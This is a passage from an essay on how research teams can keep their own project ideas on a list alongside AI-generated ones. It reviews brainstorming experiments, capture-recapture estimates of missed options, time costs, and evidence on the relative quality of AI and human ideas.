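Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on questions that the agents worked on for six days. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, and found nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers. The agents received questions that experts had already judged worth months of work, so neither test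 measured whether agents can find such questions themselves.

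## Tests of ways to keep people's own options on the list

In the trials of AI researchers so far, people chose the problems. A team that also asks an AI to list problems may want to keep its own ideas on the list. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, but on tasks such as listing arguments, university majors or objectives, not research projects.

### Writing a list before reading the AI's

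The simplest procedure is to have people write down their own ideas before they read the AI's. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people recruited online. Participants listed arguments for a claim, either that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions or that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half of them could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after writing at least three ideas of their own.

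| | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas (higher means more overlap) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Minutes spent | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Confidence in own creativity, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The difference in the number of ideas could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The difference in similarity is statistically clearer, but part of it comes from the design, because people cannot copy ideas they have not seen. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly, and the small difference favoured people who had the AI from the start. Writing first therefore kept more of people's own ideas on the list without making the list broader. Nobody rated the quality of the ideas.

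Some participants who started with the AI said its suggestions left them little to add. One wrote that "it was difficult to think of something more creative than AI". Qin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which seeing other people's ideas during brainstorming reduced diversity, but also one in which early exposure to examples improved creativity.

Ideas can also become less varied after people have written their own, depending on how the AI responds. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote an idea and then refined it with an AI. The refined ideas were less diverse than the originals when the AI led the work or made suggestions, but the study did not find this when the AI asked questions. The analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it suggests that a team should save its original list before discussing it with a model.

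A person's own first idea can also narrow later ones. In an experiment Gettys describes, participants read about a young man who takes over a small-town Ford dealership. The researchers asked each participant to explain how either his personality or the economy led the business to succeed or fail. When participants then wrote other scenarios, they tended to return to the cause they had just used. Writing options before seeing the AI's keeps its ideas from narrowing a person's list, but the person's own first idea still can, which is a reason to collect lists from several people.

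### Separate lists and group discussion

People list more good options when they work alone and then pool their lists than when they brainstorm by talking, as teams often do. Gettys's group tested this by telling participants which classes a student had taken and asking them to name the student's possible majors. The researchers knew how common each major was among students who took those classes, so they could calculate the probability that a list contained the student's true major.

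| Who made the list | Probability that it contained the true major |
|---|---|
| One person | 0.335 |
| Four people talking together | 0.427 |
| Four people listing separately, lists pooled | 0.540 |
| Every major with at least a 2% chance | 0.906 |

Pooling four people's knowledge added 0.205 to one person's result, but the gain was 0.113 smaller when the four talked. The researchers estimated the figure for pooled lists by combining individuals' answers. Even the pooled lists missed the true major almost half the time, so having four people work separately does not guarantee a complete list.

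A second experiment used the parking problem and included a condition that resembles working with an AI. Two people sat in different rooms while a computer passed each person's ideas to the other. Each believed the other's ideas came from an experimental AI program that was trying to help them. These pairs listed 41% more actions than pairs who worked separately, but about two-thirds of the extra actions were minor variations on the partner's ideas. Their overall score was about 7% higher, which could be due to chance. Pairs who talked face to face did worse than either of these groups, and not significantly better than one person alone.

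In these experiments, discussion was a poor way to produce options. It may still be useful for combining and criticising them, which neither experiment measured. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) recommends that group members first list items alone and then take turns adding one at a time, so that everyone's contributions reach the shared list.

### Prompts that lengthen people's lists

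A team can also get more ideas from each person before it turns to an AI. Bond, Carlson and Keeney found that people overlook about half of their own objectives. They then asked 94 students why they had missed so many when choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said in some form that they had thought too narrowly and 36% that they had not thought hard enough. The researchers went on to test remedies for both problems.

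Their first experiment is the closest to choosing what to research. Twenty doctoral students in business listed what mattered to them in a dissertation topic, averaging 7.25 objectives. They then saw headings, such as professional objectives after graduating, and added another 4.5. They rated the additions 7.3 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.7 for their original objectives. When they checked a master list of 34 objectives, they found about nine more that were relevant.

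Examples worked less well than headings. In the second experiment, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a business school. Those who first saw four sample objectives later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives on the master list that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those who started with a blank page. Students who received headings also missed 7.9, although they wrote down more objectives than the blank-page group. Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples anchored people. A team that starts by asking an AI for a few examples could have the same problem.

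The third experiment tested six ways of asking people to try again. After 295 MBA students had listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, the researchers gave each student one of the six requests. Five of the requests began by explaining that people usually list fewer than half of their objectives at first and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Request | Objectives added on average | Students who added any |
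|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Explanation, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Explanation, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Explanation, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Explanation, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Explanation, then add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Simply asking people to check their lists had almost no effect. The explanation made the biggest difference, and a higher target raised the number further, although students who were asked for nine added about five on average. Students rated the additions about as important as their original objectives (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9). Some additions may have repeated earlier objectives in other words, so their number does not show how complete the lists became. Bond and colleagues suggest that people aim to double the length of their first list.

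These experiments measured objectives, but better objectives can also lead to better options. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (Siebert, 2016) found that people thought of better alternatives when prompted with their objectives. This helped regardless of experience, and in some contexts could make up for a lack of it. Part of the benefit came from considering more objectives while thinking of alternatives. A research team could apply this by taking its aims one at a time and asking which projects would serve each.

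### Estimating how many options nobody listed

Once people and an AI have written separate lists, the overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many options both have missed, as in the earlier example of two researchers who each listed ten projects. Biologists call this method capture-recapture because they tag one sample of animals and count how many of them turn up in a second sample.

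*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula, in which the estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the number of items on both. Suppose people list 12 projects, an AI lists 40, and 6 appear on both. The AI has found half of the people's projects. If it has also found half of all possible projects, the total is 12 × 40 / 6 = 80. The two lists contain 46 different projects, so about 34 are on neither.

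An overlap this small makes the estimate very uncertain. If there really were 80 projects and the lists were random, the overlap could easily be 4 or 8 by chance, which would give an estimate of 120 or 60. The simple formula is also biased for small samples, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* notes. A common correction lowers the estimate in the example from 80 to about 75.

The more serious problem is that people and AI models both tend to list obvious ideas. Suppose there are really 280 possible projects, of which 20 are obvious and 260 are unusual. People list 8 obvious projects and 4 unusual ones, while the AI lists 14 obvious projects and 26 unusual ones. Even if each list is a random sample within the two groups, the expected overlap comes almost entirely from the obvious projects:

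- 14 of the 20 obvious projects are on the AI's list, so it should include 5.6 of the people's 8.
- 26 of the 260 unusual projects are on the AI's list, so it should include 0.4 of the people's 4.

The expected overlap is therefore 6, and the formula again gives 80, although the true total is 280. The team would think 34 projects were missing when the real number was 234.

The estimate can also be too high, because the lists will overlap very little if an AI mostly proposes ways to combine existing methods and people mostly propose ways to replace them. The result also depends on what counts as the same project, so the team should decide how detailed the comparison will be before counting.

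If several people list projects separately, the team can estimate how many projects they all missed from the number that appear on only one or two lists. *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, describes an estimator called Chao2 that gives a lower bound on the total, including items nobody listed. Suppose six researchers list 40 different projects between them, with 24 on only one list and 8 on exactly two. The estimated number of missing projects is 24² / (2 × 8) = 36, or 30 after an adjustment for the small number of lists. The estimate is accurate only if the rarest projects are about equally likely to occur to people. Otherwise the true number is probably higher.

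Researchers have applied these methods to ideas before. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* used capture-recapture on causes that people named, and *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) used related estimators to predict how many new items a crowd would add to a list if more people contributed. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) had GPT-4 write about 1,200 product ideas for students in a single session and estimated from the repetitions how many different ideas it could produce. They counted two ideas as the same if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.8. For example, two compact kits for quick clothing repairs had a similarity of 0.82.

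The estimate was about 3,700 ideas with a basic prompt and 4,700 with a prompt that told the model to write a short list, make the ideas bolder and more different, and then describe them. Changing the prompt raised the estimate by about a quarter, although the number of possible products had not changed. Meincke and colleagues point out that the method estimates how many ideas a particular technique can find, not how many exist. They also found that 100 ideas from MBA students were more diverse than GPT-4's. But none of these studies used the overlap between a list from people and one from an AI to estimate what both had missed, so checking a team's list of research projects this way is a new application. A large estimate would be a good reason to keep looking, but a small one would be only weak evidence that little is missing.

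### What the procedures cost in researchers' time

All of these procedures take little time compared with the research they influence. The table gives rough figures for a team of four. The times are assumptions, since most of the experiments did not measure them in research projects.

| Step | Researchers' time |
|---|---|
| Each person lists projects alone for 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Each person spends 10 minutes trying to double the list | 40 minutes |
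| One person merges the four lists | 30 minutes |
| One person compares the result with the AI's list and estimates what is missing | 30 minutes |

The total is three hours, which costs $450 at $150 an hour, the rate in the August trial of automated alignment researchers. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year at the same rate costs $300,000, so the procedures would pay for themselves if they made a one-year project 0.15% more valuable. The first step may add no cost, because four people who brainstorm together for 20 minutes also use 80 minutes in total.

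The bigger burden comes later, when the team has to assess the additional projects. If it can read only ten proposals carefully, each place it reserves for a person's idea leaves one fewer for AI ideas.

### When reserving places for people's ideas wastes effort

The strongest evidence against reserving places comes from product design. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues compared students' ideas for new products with GPT-4's and asked potential customers how likely they were to buy each one. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. Better writing did not explain this, because the students' ideas did no better after an AI rewrote them in its own style.

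If the two pools are equally large and vary equally around their averages, a sevenfold advantage in the top tenth means the AI's ideas are about one standard deviation better on average. The next table gives the average value of the best of ten proposals based on this figure, assuming normal distributions and perfect judging, on a scale where a typical human idea is worth 0.

| Source of the ten proposals | AI ideas unrelated | AI ideas correlated at 0.8 |
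|---|---|---|
| All from the AI | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| Five from the AI, five from people | 2.23 | 1.82 |
| All from people | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Giving half the places to people lowers the result by 0.31 if the AI's ideas succeed or fail independently of each other. If they tend to succeed or fail together, it raises the result by 0.13, even though people's ideas are much worse on average.

Terwiesch and colleagues also found ways to make AI ideas more varied. They scored sets of ideas by average distance, the diversity measure described earlier. The students' ideas scored 0.773, and GPT-4o's scored 0.679 with a plain prompt. When people chose the problems and the AI proposed solutions, the score rose to 0.739, which fits the benefit of human starting directions in the weak-to-strong trial. But telling the model to adopt randomly chosen personas did at least as well, at 0.757, without anyone choosing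 a problem. Asking the model to refine its ideas twice reduced the score to 0.575.

Generating more AI ideas improved coverage of student ideas less than it might seem. The researchers measured the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the nearest AI idea. As they increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and the distance for the hardest student idea to match fell from 0.762 to 0.711. Terwiesch and colleagues emphasise that coverage was still improving at 1,000 ideas. But Meincke and colleagues counted ideas as the same only at a distance of 0.2 or less, and by that standard the typical student idea still had no match. The distances do not measure whether the unmatched ideas were good.

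In an older experiment by Gettys's group, people's own options added almost nothing to a computer's. Students and university curriculum advisers again listed possible majors, then saw the computer's list and could add majors from it to their own. The probability that a list contained the true major rose from 0.477 to 0.57 for students and from 0.506 to 0.603 for advisers. The majors that people had listed and the computer had not had a total probability of less than 0.01, so the computer's list alone would have done about as well as people and the computer together.

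That result applies to a problem with a fixed set of answers. The researchers also built the computer's list by pooling many other people's answers, so the result shows how little one person adds to a large human pool. An AI trained on published papers might likewise make a team's suggestions redundant on a well-studied alignment problem. This is less likely if the team knows about failed experiments or internal results that the AI has not seen.

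A team can test how many places to reserve for people's ideas. It can merge the human and AI lists, rewrite every entry in the same style, hide where each came from, and record which projects it chooses and how they turn out. If people's ideas rarely make the shortlist over several rounds, the team can reserve fewer places for them. Early rounds should keep some human ideas whatever their scores, because the team can't learn whether the judges were wrong about a project that never runs.
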